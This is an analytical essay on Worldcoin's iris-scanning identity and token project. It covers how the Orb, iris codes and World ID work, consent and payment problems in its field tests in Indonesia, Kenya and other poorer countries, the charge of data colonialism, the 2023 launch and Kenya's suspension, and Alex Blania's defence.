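# Worldcoin's iris scans in poorer countries: the charge of exploitation and Alex Blania's defence

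## What Worldcoin collects, what it gives, and why it wanted everyone

Worldcoin photographs people's irises to certify that each is a real person who has not signed up before, and gives its users its own cryptocurrency. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, founded it with Max Novendstern and Alex Blania, a former doctoral student in physics. It was renamed World in October 2024, but much of the dispute over it dates from before then. Journalists, scholars and digital-rights groups accuse the project of building its system with data from poor people in Kenya, Indonesia, Argentina and elsewhere, who accepted a small payment for their biometric data without understanding how it would be used. Blania answers that nobody has to sign up, that the project gives digital money and identity to people who have neither, and that it gives everyone a share in the wealth AI will create.

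Tools for Humanity, a private company in San Francisco and Munich, builds the Orb, the chrome sphere that takes the photographs, and its accompanying app. Blania runs the company and Altman chairs it. Novendstern had moved on to an AI investment project by the public launch in July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported. The project also has a non-profit, the Worldcoin Foundation, which dates from 2022 and is based in the Cayman Islands. One of the foundation's subsidiaries, World Assets Ltd., issued the tokens, according to The Paypers' *Worldcoin project completes migration to the OP Mainnet*.

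Blania stresses this arrangement. In Buenos Aires Times' *Alex Blania* (2024), an interview in Argentina, he described Worldcoin as a protocol (a set of shared rules and software on which anyone may build) plus a foundation, and predicted that within a year it would be open regardless of what he said or did. But in Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, an essay from the week of the launch, the writer Molly White pointed out that as long as one group makes all the Orbs, that group alone controls them, including any backdoors.

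### From the app to the tokens

Someone who wants to join downloads World App, which is also a cryptocurrency wallet, and goes to an Orb. An Orb operator, usually an independent contractor paid on commission, handles the sign-up. The Orb's sensors check that a living person is in front of it, rather than a screen or a print-out. The Orb then photographs the face and eyes and computes an iris code, a long string of numbers that describes the iris's pattern.

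*Large-Scale MPC*, a technical paper on the matching system, gives the details. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) puts the length of an iris code at 12,800 bits, each a 0 or a 1. A second string, the mask, marks the faulty bits that the comparison should skip. Two photographs of the same eye never produce quite the same code, so the system cannot simply look for an identical entry, as a website does with a password. It measures how far apart two codes are:

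distance = usable positions where the two codes differ ÷ all usable positions

Codes from two different eyes differ in roughly half their positions, as two series of coin tosses would. Codes from the same eye differ in far fewer, and if the number falls below a set threshold, the system treats them as one person. It also tries each new code in 31 slightly rotated versions to avoid missing a match. Checking one eye against ten million stored codes therefore takes 310 million comparisons.

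If nothing matches, the newcomer receives a World ID, the credential that certifies a unique human. The cryptographer Matthew Green analysed this part of the system on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2023). The user's phone generates a secret key unrelated to the iris, and a matching public key is added to a list on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep). When the user later claims tokens, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds the secret key for some entry on the list without revealing which one. A number attached to the proof exposes a second claim by the same person without identifying them, as StatNano (2022) explained. The recipient of the proof therefore learns only that the claim comes from a unique human.

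Worldcoin also gave users tokens, called WLD. At the launch, a new user received 25 and could claim one more each week. White valued the first 25 at about $59 if sold at once. People who signed up during the earlier field tests had only a promise of tokens until WLD began trading in July 2023. Residents of the United States, the company's home country, could not claim any until the spring of 2025, when the Orbs and the currency reached six American cities (Fortune, 2025).

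### What the project kept

The answer to "what do they store?" has changed several times, and people who signed up in different years agreed to different things.

During the field tests, which began in 2021, Worldcoin kept the pictures it took. Identity Review described operators collecting images of eyes, faces and bodies, which the company wanted for improving its fraud detection. In a privacy post from that period, Worldcoin promised never to sell the data and wrote that "we can't wait to stop collecting it". Some two million people had signed up by the launch, and Context's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin collects biometrics in Mexico* said the project used the samples it gathered throughout the test phase to train its iris algorithm. The scans therefore both enrolled those people and helped develop the software that would enrol later users.

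From the launch on, the Orb deleted the images by default, but users could choose to let the project keep them. The two options were labelled "With Data Storage" and "Without Data Storage", according to The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system*. Because the software was still changing, people whose images were not stored might have to return to an Orb for another scan, at a time when, by White's count, there were 346 Orbs in the world. Green assumed that the project held the key to the encrypted pictures. Whatever the user chose, Tools for Humanity kept the iris code, a record of which public key belonged to it, and possibly a phone number or e-mail address.

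In March 2024 the project withdrew the storage option, according to The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to empower users and eliminates option allowing for storage* (2024). Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024) describes the new arrangement. The user's phone creates a pair of keys and shares the public one. The Orb encrypts the images with that key, sends them to the phone through a server that cannot read them, and deletes its own copy. In April the project gave people the right to have their iris codes deleted and introduced in-person age checks to keep out minors, according to The Block's *Worldcoin iris codes can be deleted upon request* (2024).

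In May, the Worldcoin Foundation announced that it had moved the iris codes to secure multi-party computation, in which several servers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the data. In the simplest version, the system hides a bit by tossing a coin. Server A gets the result, and server B gets the same result if the bit is 0 or the opposite result if it is 1. Each server holds what looks like a random toss, and only the two together reveal the bit. With some further mathematics, the servers can work out the distance between two codes without reassembling them.

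The foundation also said that it had securely deleted the old codes. *Worldcoin Foundation Introduces Quantum-Resilient Breakthrough in Biometric Data Security* (Kumar, 2024) quotes a more exact statement from the foundation's data protection officer, Jannick Preiwisch, who said that the deletion consisted of "permanently encrypting them to SMPC shares". The whole codes were therefore no longer stored in one place, but the system could still recognise every eye it had scanned, as it must in order to reject people who try to sign up twice.

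The protection the split gives depends on who runs the servers. *BioBind* (2026), a paper on systems of this type, notes that World ID's published protocol assumes an honest majority, meaning that most server operators do not conspire to pool the data they hold, and that all the servers follow the prescribed steps. According to CryptoSlate, the participants at launch were Tools for Humanity and the foundation's own European establishment, with outsiders still under consideration. At that point, the split protected the data much better against a thief who broke into one server than against the project itself.

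### Why an iris is not a password

Iris data is stored with such care because a person can't replace an iris the way they can replace a leaked password or a bank card. If an iris code or image gets out and someone links it to a name, the link holds for life, in any other database that uses irises. It is also unclear what else a code might reveal. White cites a question from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, about whether it might reflect a person's sex, ethnicity or medical conditions.

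I should not be read into this that a stolen iris code empties a wallet.

 

A stolen iris code is not enough to empty a wallet, because the keys that move money come from the phone, not the iris. For this reason, Green found fewer dangers than he had expected. He wrote that he still would not look into an Orb himself, though he could not quite say how it would hurt him. He worried about later uses. People lose their keys all the time, and a company that holds a record of their irises will face pressure to let them regain access with an iris scan, which would give thieves a reason to steal copies of irises.

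Permanence also matters for people who sign up for cash, because a World ID works through the key on the phone and its owner can sell it. In 2023, White noted, a seller had no way to get the account back, and the Orb would recognise their eyes if they tried to sign up again. The face check introduced with the 2024 changes lets a phone compare its user with the pictures from the Orb, which makes a bought ID less useful for services that require the check.

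### Why biometrics, and why everyone

Worldcoin began with the idea of a currency that gives each person an equal share. Such a currency fails if one person can open a thousand accounts, and e-mail addresses and phone numbers do not prevent that. The founders therefore needed proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to one real human without revealing who. According to Blania in StatNano, Chris Dixon, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the first to see that such a system had uses beyond handing out coins.

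Blania's larger argument was about AI. He told the Buenos Aires Times that he had long thought about how to tell people from machines online, and that some form of biometrics was the only solution. He argued that AI would easily get past any purely digital check, whether it relied on website puzzles or a person's online habits. He predicted that most internet traffic would come from machines, that people would stop trusting what they saw online, and that knowing who is human would become basic infrastructure for democracy. He did not want governments or the big technology companies to control that infrastructure.

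World's *Private Proof of Human* (2026) gives the project's fullest explanation of why it scans irises when phones already recognise faces. A phone compares a face with the one face it has on file, which confirms that the owner is back but cannot show that the owner has no second account. According to the paper, "human farms" could rent out human presence to machines around the clock without a check for second accounts, and government identity documents create surveillance risks. The project's launch release, which Business Wire carried, estimated that 4.4 billion people have no digitally verifiable legal identity.

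Matching faces across the whole world would produce too many false matches. If a method confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, a newcomer to a database of a billion people would falsely match about a thousand of them and could not join. The iris carries far more detail than the face, so the error rate can be far lower.

Worldcoin's promise was meant for everyone, so it could not enrol people only in rich countries. In their launch letter, *Introducing Worldcoin*, Blania and Altman (2023) offered the currency to people "simply for being human" and hoped to show a path to an AI-funded universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. According to Buterin's (2023) summary in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, Worldcoin's philosophy is that AI will make humanity rich, may destroy very many jobs and will blur the line between people and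 bots, so everyone needs both a proof of being human and an income.

### Three complaints

Critics measure the project against informed consent, which is agreement given freely by someone who understands what is taken, why, and at what risk. The dispute is over when an inducement, a reward offered to obtain that agreement, makes it less than free. Data colonialism is the view that taking data from poorer societies for the profit of firms elsewhere repeats the pattern of colonial extraction. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022) traces the term to Couldry and Mejias. The comparison has some history in biometrics, as *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) notes that colonial powers used fingerprints to track local populations.

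Accusations against Worldcoin often combine claims that need different evidence. One is that recruiters misled people. Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin’s First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects* reproduces a passage in which Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi of MIT Technology Review found that representatives offered cash, AirPods and talk of future wealth, but little information about their real intentions. Blania conceded to BuzzFeed News that communication in some places "could have been clearer and better". A full and honest explanation would resolve this complaint, regardless of what people were paid.

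A better explanation of the Orb would not resolve the complaint about money, because someone may understand exactly what it does and agree only because they need to pay the rent. Critics also say that the sums were too small. These two objections conflict, since a higher payment is a fairer price but harder for a poor person to refuse.

The charge of colonialism, which Tech Policy Press' *Worldcoin Where Techno-Optimism Meets Techno-Colonialism* raises in its headline, is about who gains from the scans, so it could hold even if every user had understood the terms and received a decent sum. Iris scans from Indonesian villages and Kenyan cities helped train software that belongs to a project with its company in San Francisco and its investors in Silicon Valley. Worldcoin replies that its token is meant to make every user a part-owner, but the strength of that reply depends on how large a share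 users actually hold.

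## The field tests of 2021 and 2022 and the charge of colonialism

Most of the evidence about how Worldcoin ran its field tests comes from two investigations of April 2022. Richard Nieva and Aman Sethi of BuzzFeed News examined the recruiting operation using confidential presentations, contracts, marketing materials and more than 100 screenshots of chats between Orb operators and Worldcoin executives. They also interviewed eight current and former operators in Africa, Asia and Europe. The operators feared retaliation, so the article omits their names and countries, which makes it hard to tell whether a given complaint was local or general.

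MIT Technology Review published Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi's investigation a day later and printed it in May as *Coin of the realm*. Guo and Renaldi spent more time with the people being scanned. They interviewed more than 35 people in Indonesia, Kenya, Sudan, Ghana, Chile and Norway, among them recruits, recruiters and people whom recruiters had failed to persuade. They also watched a sign-up event in Indonesia, read chat groups and app reviews, interviewed Blania by video and sent the company seven pages of findings and questions.

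Neither team surveyed users at random, so their work can't show what share of recruits felt misled. But the teams used different sources and reached much the same findings, which some of the company's own documents support.

By March 2022 operators had scanned about 450,000 people in 24 countries. Fourteen of those countries were developing by the World Bank's standards and eight were in Africa, according to a passage from the MIT article quoted in Pixel Envy. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Web3 and communities at risk* (2022) placed all 450,000 people in the Global South, which can't be right, since operators also worked in Germany, France and Norway. Neither investigation gives the number of people scanned in each country, which would show how heavily the project relied on poorer ones, but Guo and Renaldi reported that most of the testing took place in developing countries.

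### The queue at the village school

In December 2021 Iyus Ruswandi, a 35-year-old furniture maker in the Indonesian village of Gunungguruh, joined a long queue at an Islamic elementary school. His mother had told him that a technology company was giving out social aid there. Village officials handed out numbered tickets to keep order, while Worldcoin's representatives took down e-mail addresses and phone numbers and pointed an Orb at people's faces. Ruswandi asked which charity this was but learned nothing beyond what his mother had told him.

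He traded a little cryptocurrency himself and later concluded that the event was a data collection drive disguised as a token giveaway. Many of his neighbours knew the internet only through the Facebook app that came with their phones, so the recruiters first had to set up e-mail accounts for them. He wondered why a new currency would start with poor villagers and not with people who already liked cryptocurrency.

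The event was easy to mistake for state aid. The school's head told Guo and Renaldi that the government often gave out aid packages during the pandemic, and that he had to explain to villagers that this was a foreign company's project. He had heard only the evening before that Worldcoin would use his school, and he felt unable to refuse because the instruction came from a more senior official.

He said the official paid 2,000 rupiah (about 14 cents) for each successful scan, or roughly $24 for the 170 people he thought had come. Her superior said the money was for coffee and cigarettes, a euphemism for tips to officials. It came from the firm that handled Worldcoin's business in Indonesia. Guo and Renaldi wrote that Indonesian law forbids nearly all such payments. Worldcoin replied that it had not known of them and was investigating what it called an isolated incident. It also said that most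 or all of the money might have covered real operating costs, such as permits or the use of a building, but the officials' own accounts contradict this.

These sums are tiny, but they bear on Blania's point that nobody has to sign up. Ruswandi could have gone home, but someone who queues in front of village officials for what looks like public aid is hardly weighing an offer from a San Francisco company. The villagers also did not know that some of the officials were taking money to help.

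Recruiters elsewhere used other methods. Worldcoin's staff asked to hold a cryptocurrency workshop at an Islamic high school in West Java, but Guo and Renaldi found that the staff were too busy signing up about a dozen students to explain much in the 45 minutes they had. At least one student was 15, too young under Worldcoin's own terms. In Sudan, operators who struggled to explain digital money to people without e-mail addresses held a prize draw for AirPods and got some 20,000 sign-ups. TechCabal's *Kenyans are scanning their irises in exchange for Worldcoin tokens* (2023) reported that the project enlisted students and unemployed young people to recruit in Nairobi shopping malls through much of 2022.

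*AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (2023), a paper on ways of proving identity online, reports that Worldcoin operators in several regions were reprimanded for faking scans, stealing tokens and, in rare cases, trying to scan people who did not want to be scanned.

Blania acknowledged some "friction" to Guo and Renaldi and said it was because the company was young. "You looked at the testing operation of a Series A company", he said, meaning one that had only recently raised its first large round of investment. He described it as a few people trying to make something work, not an Uber with hundreds of staff who had done this many times.

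A small team may well ship Orbs that overheat, pay its operators late or fail to notice what a contractor does in a village. Its size explains less well why the company chose to enter 24 countries before it had consent forms in their languages. It was not short of money, since Andreessen Horowitz had just led a $100 million investment that valued it at $3 billion. Pixel Envy objected that a company hoping to reach a billion people by 2023 can't plead that it is small.

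### What recruits and recruiters earned

People who looked into the Orb received a reward, and those who brought them there received a commission. Accounts of Worldcoin often confuse the two, though they differed in size and, more importantly, in kind. The table combines the figures from both investigations.

| Who | Amount | In what form |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit, for most of 2021 | $20 | Worldcoin tokens that nobody could yet trade; some people could choose bitcoin |
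| Recruit, from late 2021 | 25 WLD | Tokens that nobody could yet trade |
| Orb operator | $3 per sign-up, $6 for each one above target | Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar |
| Recruiter under an operator, Kenya | 50 to 100 shillings per scan ($0.44 to $0.88) | Local currency |

Until the autumn of 2021, Worldcoin let some early recruits take $20 in bitcoin, which they could spend, to learn what motivated people. After that, recruits held what Guo and Renaldi compared to an IOU. The company could not say how many tokens $20 would come to, and it warned in its contract for operators that it might never issue them. Guo and Renaldi give the later reward as $25, while BuzzFeed News gives it as 25 WLD. Nobody could convert one into the other while the token had no price.

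Operators' earnings depended on how quickly they signed people up. According to BuzzFeed News, the usual target was about 500 sign-ups a week, which brought in $1,500. An operator who fell short two weeks in a row had to give up the Orb, and one who passed 700 two weeks in a row could get another. Operators paid their recruiters out of this income.

Bryan Mtembei, a recent civil engineering graduate in the Kenyan city of Nakuru, signed up between 150 and 200 people at 50 shillings each, earning between $66 and $88. Willis Okach, a student in Nairobi, signed up 50 people in two days at 100 shillings each, earning about $44. If their operators received the usual $3 per sign-up, the two men got between 15 and 30 per cent of it.

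Mtembei told Guo and Renaldi that he had wanted training but was told only to bring in more people and earn more money. He estimated that about 40 per cent of those he approached worried about handing over biometric data. He had worried too, and a representative had referred him to a white paper, a full technical account of the project, which did not exist. Worldcoin said its shorter blog posts served that purpose.

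One operator told BuzzFeed News that a Worldcoin representative had advised them to "just tell people it's free money". The company's written guidelines forbade operators to call the token a "great investment". But the operators had weekly targets, and they would have lost $3 each time a careful explanation led a doubtful person to decline.

In March 2022 Worldcoin changed the terms in some markets. Recruits could now claim 2.5 WLD a week for ten weeks, and the operator earned $5.30 if they came back for at least three of these claims and $0.60 if they did not. An operator therefore needed just over half of all recruits to return in order to earn as much as before:

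5.30 × share who return + 0.60 × share who do not = 3, so the share who return must be about 51%

The change was arguably an improvement for recruits, because operators no longer profited from signing up people with no interest in the project. It also moved the risk onto operators, who had to persuade people to keep claiming a token that had no price. Their earnings fell, and some announced a strike from 1 April.

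By then the recruiters were also taking the blame for the missing money. "Its now more than 3 months, what did you do with our eyes?" one recruit wrote. One team had received hundreds of angry messages, and some of its recruiters disconnected their SIM cards to escape them.

### What the pictures were for

The consent form did contain an answer to that question. According to BuzzFeed News, it listed "training of our neural network for the recognition of human irises" among the purposes and allowed Worldcoin to share data with third parties. But the form, the privacy policy and the terms were all in English. Elias Okwara of the digital-rights group Access Now said most Kenyans speak Kiswahili, and this alone made it hard to explain to someone what would happen to their data. Ángel Rodriguez, a metro guard in Santiago, told Guo and Renaldi that he had ticked a box to accept terms he could not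 read. By Worldcoin's own account, its app had no link to the data consent form until late 2021. Guo and Renaldi wrote that the field tests had been running for at least a year by then.

Worldcoin replied that operators explained the documents to people in their own languages and that it would soon publish the privacy form in six languages. A spokesperson, Anastasia Golovina, told Guo and Renaldi that all users in the field tests were fully informed about what data the company collected and how it would use them. None of the people they interviewed agreed. Nobody had told them that they were test users, that pictures of their faces and bodies would train the Orb's software, or that they could ask for deletion. The recruiters among them did not know these things either, so they could not have told the people they signed up. Blania's concession that communication could have been clearer is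 true, but it understates the failure to tell people the main facts.

In October 2021, when 130,000 people had signed up, Fortune (2021) reported Worldcoin's claim that it did not save any photos of users' eyes and kept only a code. Worldcoin planned to do this in the finished product but was not yet doing it.

Some critics have gone further than the evidence. In *Common Sensing*, an essay in New Left Review, Hito Steyerl writes that the MIT reporters, Guo and Renaldi, came to see the currency and the talk of a universal basic income as an afterthought, and training OpenAI's neural networks as the chief goal. Guo and Renaldi did conclude that the test users served mostly as raw material, but for Worldcoin's own networks, which had to recognise irises and detect fraud. The consent form also refers to the company's own network. Sam Altman's part in both companies may explain the confusion.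 The form's clause about third parties would have permitted a transfer to someone else, but neither investigation reports one, and Steyerl offers no further evidence.

Blania told BuzzFeed News it was "just very wrong" to suggest that the project existed to harvest eyeballs for a currency that might prove worthless. He said the team had not wanted to build hardware, let alone a biometric device, but "it's just the only solution we found" to keep anyone from taking more than one share. The need to exclude duplicates explains why Worldcoin required a scan, but not why the company kept the pictures, and it has no bearing on what recruits should have been told about that.

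### The colonial argument

MIT Technologist compares Worldcoin's scans in Argentina with the United Fruit Company, the American firm whose power over Central American states gave rise to the term "banana republic". The argument is harder to make about Worldcoin because bananas grow only in warm countries, whereas people everywhere have irises. A critic therefore has to show why Worldcoin went to poorer countries for irises it could have scanned in San Francisco.

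Pete Howson, who studies cryptocurrency and international development at Northumbria University, told Guo and Renaldi that the field tests were a case of crypto-colonialism. By this he means that people impose blockchain experiments on vulnerable communities because those communities can't push back. He thinks it more harmful than other digital colonialism because in a decentralised system hardly anyone is accountable when something goes wrong. (The term is older than its use for cryptocurrency. Steyerl traces it to the anthropologist Michael Herzfeld, who applied it some twenty years earlier to countries such as Greece and Thailand, independent in name but dependent in practice.)

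Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist, attributed the choice of countries to regulation. She said that companies are racing for data and go to the developing world because the rules in Europe and the United States are strict.

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's broader idea of data colonialism, as *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* presents it, covers taking people's data without their consent and failing to consult them about its use. On that account, the English forms and the silence about training would count against Worldcoin even in a rich country. The narrower charge, that Worldcoin took advantage of poorer countries in particular, rests on four claims: that scans are cheaper where people are poor, that they are easier to get where the law is weak, that they are useful mainly to people elsewhere, and that those who gave them can't easily contest what happened.

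Guo and Renaldi wrote that the promise of less than half a dollar could get people in Kenya to give up their biometric data but would achieve little in Norway or the United States. However, that sum looks like Mtembei's commission. The people he signed up were promised tokens, and neither investigation reports that recruits in poorer countries were offered less. BuzzFeed News also did not report a lower standard commission for operators in those countries.

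Poverty made the scans cheap indirectly. A promise of $20 tempts more people where $20 is several days' income, and a graduate without a job will recruit strangers for 44 cents each. Worldcoin therefore got more sign-ups for the same money. At the standard $3 per scan, commissions for all 450,000 scans would have come to about $1.35 million, a small sum beside the $100 million investment.

The law is more complicated than Arora suggests. Worldcoin scanned people in Germany and Norway, where European data protection rules apply, and although it said that regulation kept it from offering the service in the United States, it signed up many Americans at cryptocurrency conferences. Kenya had a data protection law that required approval before anyone sent biometric data abroad, but it lacked an established regulator. Worldcoin had been collecting data there since as early as 31 May 2021, according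 to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, yet the country's data commissioner told BuzzFeed News the following spring that her office "was not aware" of it.

*Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty* (Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczyńska, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of the Kenyan case, finds that Worldcoin complied minimally with the data protection rules, took advantage of legal uncertainty, used cryptocurrency as an incentive to grow fast and lobbied the executive branch. A new law that nobody yet enforces may suit a fast-growing company better than no law, since the company can say that it complies.

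Worldcoin said it had always tried to test in a sample of countries that represented the world, and Blania said the tests were mainly meant to show how the Orb performed in different conditions. He told BuzzFeed News that in Kenya's heat, reflections appeared on the device that the team had never seen in its German office. According to an account on OODA Loop, early Orbs had particular trouble with Asian people's eyes. The need for such tests is Blania's best answer to the charge, because a device developed only on European eyes would have shut out the people whom the project promised to include. Most of humanity lives in developing countries, so a representative sample would have to draw most of its people from there.

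Needing to test in Kenya and Indonesia did not justify leaving the testers uninformed. Operators were told in their contract to think of themselves as product testers, while the people they scanned heard about free money or aid. The benefits were also unequal at the time. By 2022 the company had its training data, and Worldcoin had set aside a fifth of all tokens for its staff and investors. The villagers had a claim on a token that did not yet trade and a credential with almost no use. Whether they would later share in the gains depended on the launch.

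Howson's claim that people could not push back was largely true for individual recruits. Someone in Gunungguruh who felt cheated could complain to a recruiter who knew little more than they did. Worldcoin warned users in its consent form that they might find it harder to assert their privacy rights in American courts. The right to withdraw consent was also of little use to people who had not heard of it.

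Police in Zimbabwe detained Worldcoin operators while the field tests were still going on. Kenyans had already fought their government over Huduma Namba, a national biometric identity scheme, and Mutung'u and colleagues find that political, legal and regulatory resistance eventually closed Worldcoin's project in the country too. Kenyan organisations took the company to the High Court and won, but not until May 2025, almost four years after the first scans. Citizen Digital's *Worldcoin deletes data collected from Kenyans* reported that the company deleted the data it had collected there.

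## The 2023 launch, payment to people in need, and Blania's defence

Until July 2023, Worldcoin had only promised tokens to the people it scanned. On 24 July the project launched worldwide and its WLD token began trading, so a scan could bring in cash within days. Quartz reported that more than 2 million people received over 43 million WLD on launch day. Those who had waited since 2021 could now collect their tokens, which addressed the angriest complaint from the field tests. But the prospect of cash also made a scan harder to refuse for anyone short of money.

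### Nine days in Nairobi

Brian Mwangi arrived at a Quickmart supermarket in Nairobi at 5 a.m. because he had seen so much talk of free money on TikTok and Instagram. Hundreds of people went to at least 13 of the chain's branches that Friday, according to Nation's *Kenyans scanning their eyeballs for Sh7,000 Worldcoin cryptocurrency tokens*. James Makau, a motorcycle taxi rider who had already signed up, showed the paper's reporters that he had made 6,461 shillings, about $45, by swapping his tokens for Tether and selling that for shillings.

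Many newcomers did not know how to do that, and people in the crowd offered to buy their tokens on the spot. A Worldcoin agent told Quartz that these buyers paid 1,000 shillings, about $7, for tokens worth about $60. One woman sold $120 worth of tokens for $20. Worldcoin did not set these prices, but it was paying beginners in tokens that they needed help to spend.

Jackson Maina, still unemployed five years after graduating, told Quartz: "I need the money to settle some bills, we can talk about privacy later."

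On 28 July Kenya's data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, warned people not to let Worldcoin collect their iris data without a proper explanation. *Photos* (Veronicah, 2023) reported that thousands lined up at Nairobi's international convention centre on 1 August until the authorities dispersed them, citing security. On 2 August, nine days after the launch, the interior minister, Kithure Kindiki, suspended the project. *Kenya becomes the first country to suspend Sam Altman’s Worldcoin A.I.-crypto scheme* (Meyer, 2023) repeated a Reuters figure that more than 350,000 Kenyans had signed up by then.

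Kindiki said that government agencies would look into whether the scheme was legal, whether the data was safe and what "the harvesters" planned to do with it. Worldcoin said it had paused sign-ups out of caution and to reduce the crowds. According to Kenyans.co.ke's *WorldCoin Owner Responds to Kenya Suspension*, Blania apologised to Kenyans "for the delay" and looked forward to resuming.

A parliamentary committee investigated and reported on 27 September. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Ad Hoc Committee Report on inquiry into Worldcoin activities in Kenya* reports the committee's findings that Worldcoin had started work before applying to register as a data controller and had continued after the authorities told it to stop. The committee also called the aim of decentralising money a threat to statehood, and its members had raised fears of tax evasion and terrorism during the inquiry. Those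 fears have little to do with the people who queued to be scanned, but the registration finding does concern them, because registering would have brought the project before the data commissioner before it scanned anyone.

### Who came for the money

Argentina was in an economic crisis when Worldcoin arrived. By May 2024 the project had scanned at least 500,000 eyeballs there, according to the Buenos Aires Times. Lucas Real, a 22-year-old from the suburbs of Buenos Aires, describes his experience in Orato's *Easy money or desperation?* (2023). His father had been out of work for two years, and Real had broken off his studies to take a full-time job. He spent an hour on a packed train, walked two kilometres and joined a 200-metre queue. He withdrew $60, which bought food for two days. He could not withdraw the rest of his balance from the app, and its value fell.

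Real had mined Ethereum on his own computer and knew how to turn the tokens into pesos. He had doubts in the queue and felt "demeaned" in front of the Orb, but went ahead because of his "dire need for money". He later felt deceived, mainly because the tokens had not delivered what he expected. A better consent form would probably not have changed his decision, so his case fits the complaint about money rather than the one about misleading recruiters.

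He thought that this would be unlikely to happen in a developed country, but people queued in rich cities too. Reporters visited booths in Nairobi, Bengaluru and Hong Kong and found that in all three cities people signed up mainly for the bonuses and relatively few knew what the project was for, according to a summary of their report quoted by the forum user 0x815. The news site Rest of World gave the motive in its headline, "Easy $50", which the cryptocurrency podcast Unchained listed in its show notes. BusinessWorld's *‘Verified human’* described a queue at a cryptocurrency conference in Tokyo. In Hong Kong, each of three sites signed up about 200 people on the first day, the most in any of the 20 launch countries, according to Newsio, which cited the South China Morning Post.

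A long queue is therefore weak evidence of desperation, since $50 for a short scan attracts plenty of people who could do without it. Hong Kong also has many poor residents, so the people queuing there may not be well off. People differ in how much they lose by refusing. A conference visitor in Tokyo who refused lost a small windfall, while Real would have lost two days' food. Ryan Sean Adams, who does not urgently need the money, told Blania in Bankless' *Can Worldcoin Fix The Internet's 99% Bot Problem?* (2025) that about $50 was not enough to get him in front of an Orb, though $5,000 might be.

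### Is it exploitation?

On launch day, the US-based Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) accused Worldcoin of "bribing the poorest and most vulnerable people to turn over unchangeable biometrics". "Bribing" seems the wrong word to me.

 A bribe pays someone to betray a duty, and nobody has a duty to keep their irises private.

The argument behind the word is stronger. Someone who cannot pay for food will care far more about $60 today than about a danger that may arrive in ten years, and may be right to. But the danger is no smaller because the person is poor. Real's money was gone in two days, but his irises will identify him for life. If the data leak, or a later owner of the project finds a new use for them, he cannot undo the scan by returning the $60. Worldcoin, meanwhile, has gained another verified user. A deal can leave both sides better off at the time and still be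 exploitative if one side accepts the other's terms only out of need.

This version of the charge can hold even if nobody lied and no harm has happened yet. The Conversation adds that paying for sensitive data arguably turns privacy, a human right, into a luxury for the wealthy. Fatemeh Fannizadeh, a lawyer in the cryptocurrency industry, told DL News that Worldcoin had gone to regions where people badly needed small sums and would give up biometric data more easily. Rest of World described a growing network of intermediaries who also made a business of that need, talking people into scans amid inflation and unemployment.

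One can reply that Maina was not confused, and that he put his bills ahead of his privacy, as an adult is entitled to do. Forbidding the deal would have left him with the bills and without the $59, and Kenya's suspension did this to the people still waiting. A ban on paying the poor would also treat them as less able to judge a risk than the conference visitors in Tokyo, who faced the same risk. That risk may be modest, since a stolen iris code does not give access to anyone's wallet.

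This is a good argument against a ban, but it does not show that the terms were fair. In the spring of 2024 Worldcoin let users keep their own images and have their iris codes deleted. If a regulator had required both before the launch, Maina could have received his $59 on safer terms. The reply also treats each scan as a private matter, but EPIC objected that Worldcoin wanted to become the default digital ID without democratic agreement. If enough people sign up and websites begin to require a World ID, people who refused the money may have to be scanned anyway.

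### Blania on access

Blania defended the project before the Kenyan committee on 6 September 2023, saying it aimed to create universal access to the global economy regardless of country or background, according to The Standard's *Worldcoin building global identity network, MPs told*. In 2025 he told Bankless that he hoped for a kind of "internet citizenship", an identity and a means of payment that would work the same for billions of people wherever they came from. He considered the Orb the only way to achieve this if the system was to be large, inclusive and safe against increasingly powerful AI.

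A wallet is useful to someone without a bank account, but people can have one without being scanned. By Blania's own figures, 30 million people had a World App account in July 2025, and only about 14 million of them had gone to an Orb. In Kenya, many people already had digital money through the mobile payment service M-Pesa, and they used it to turn their WLD into money they could spend.

A World ID is also a limited form of identification. It deliberately leaves out who its holder is, so it cannot replace missing legal papers or satisfy a bank that has to know its customer's name.

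Proof of uniqueness has some financial use. Blania's best example was Morpho, a lending service that paid extra interest on a small first deposit. Without a check for duplicates, a rich depositor could collect that bonus a thousand times. Blania said about 30,000 people had deposited money through World App, roughly ten times as many as on a rival network. The bonus benefits small savers, though it had reached only about 0.2 per cent of the people with a scan.

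His claim about inclusion is more convincing. World ID also accepts passports with a chip, but many of the people he wants to reach have no passport, and anyone who can get to an Orb can at least try it. But "the only way" is an overstatement, because he said in the same interview that palm-vein scans could also work and that competitors were building such devices.

### Blania on consent

The Standard's *We did not coerce anyone into scanning their eyeballs, Worldcoin CEO says* reports the second part of his testimony: the company neither mined nor sold data, and only established that someone was human and unique. Taken literally, the denial of coercion is mostly right. Coercion involves force or a threat, and nobody seems to have used either, apart from the rare operators whom the project reprimanded for trying to scan unwilling people. The 2022 investigations contain no evidence of a sale.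 But the company did use the pictures from the field tests to train its software, so it did more with them than establish that people were human and unique.

The company also denied using free tokens to induce people to sign up, according to Mariblock's *Worldcoin denies using free tokens to induce users to sign up*. This is hard to reconcile with what Blania told Bankless two years later. Asked how many people came for the incentives, he said more than half, said "that is the plan" and expected it to stay that way for about another year. He explained that the idea had always been to use the token to build up the network until it was useful in itself. Inducements are common and often harmless, but Blania cannot treat the sign-ups as proof that people wanted a World ID when the plan was to attract them with money.

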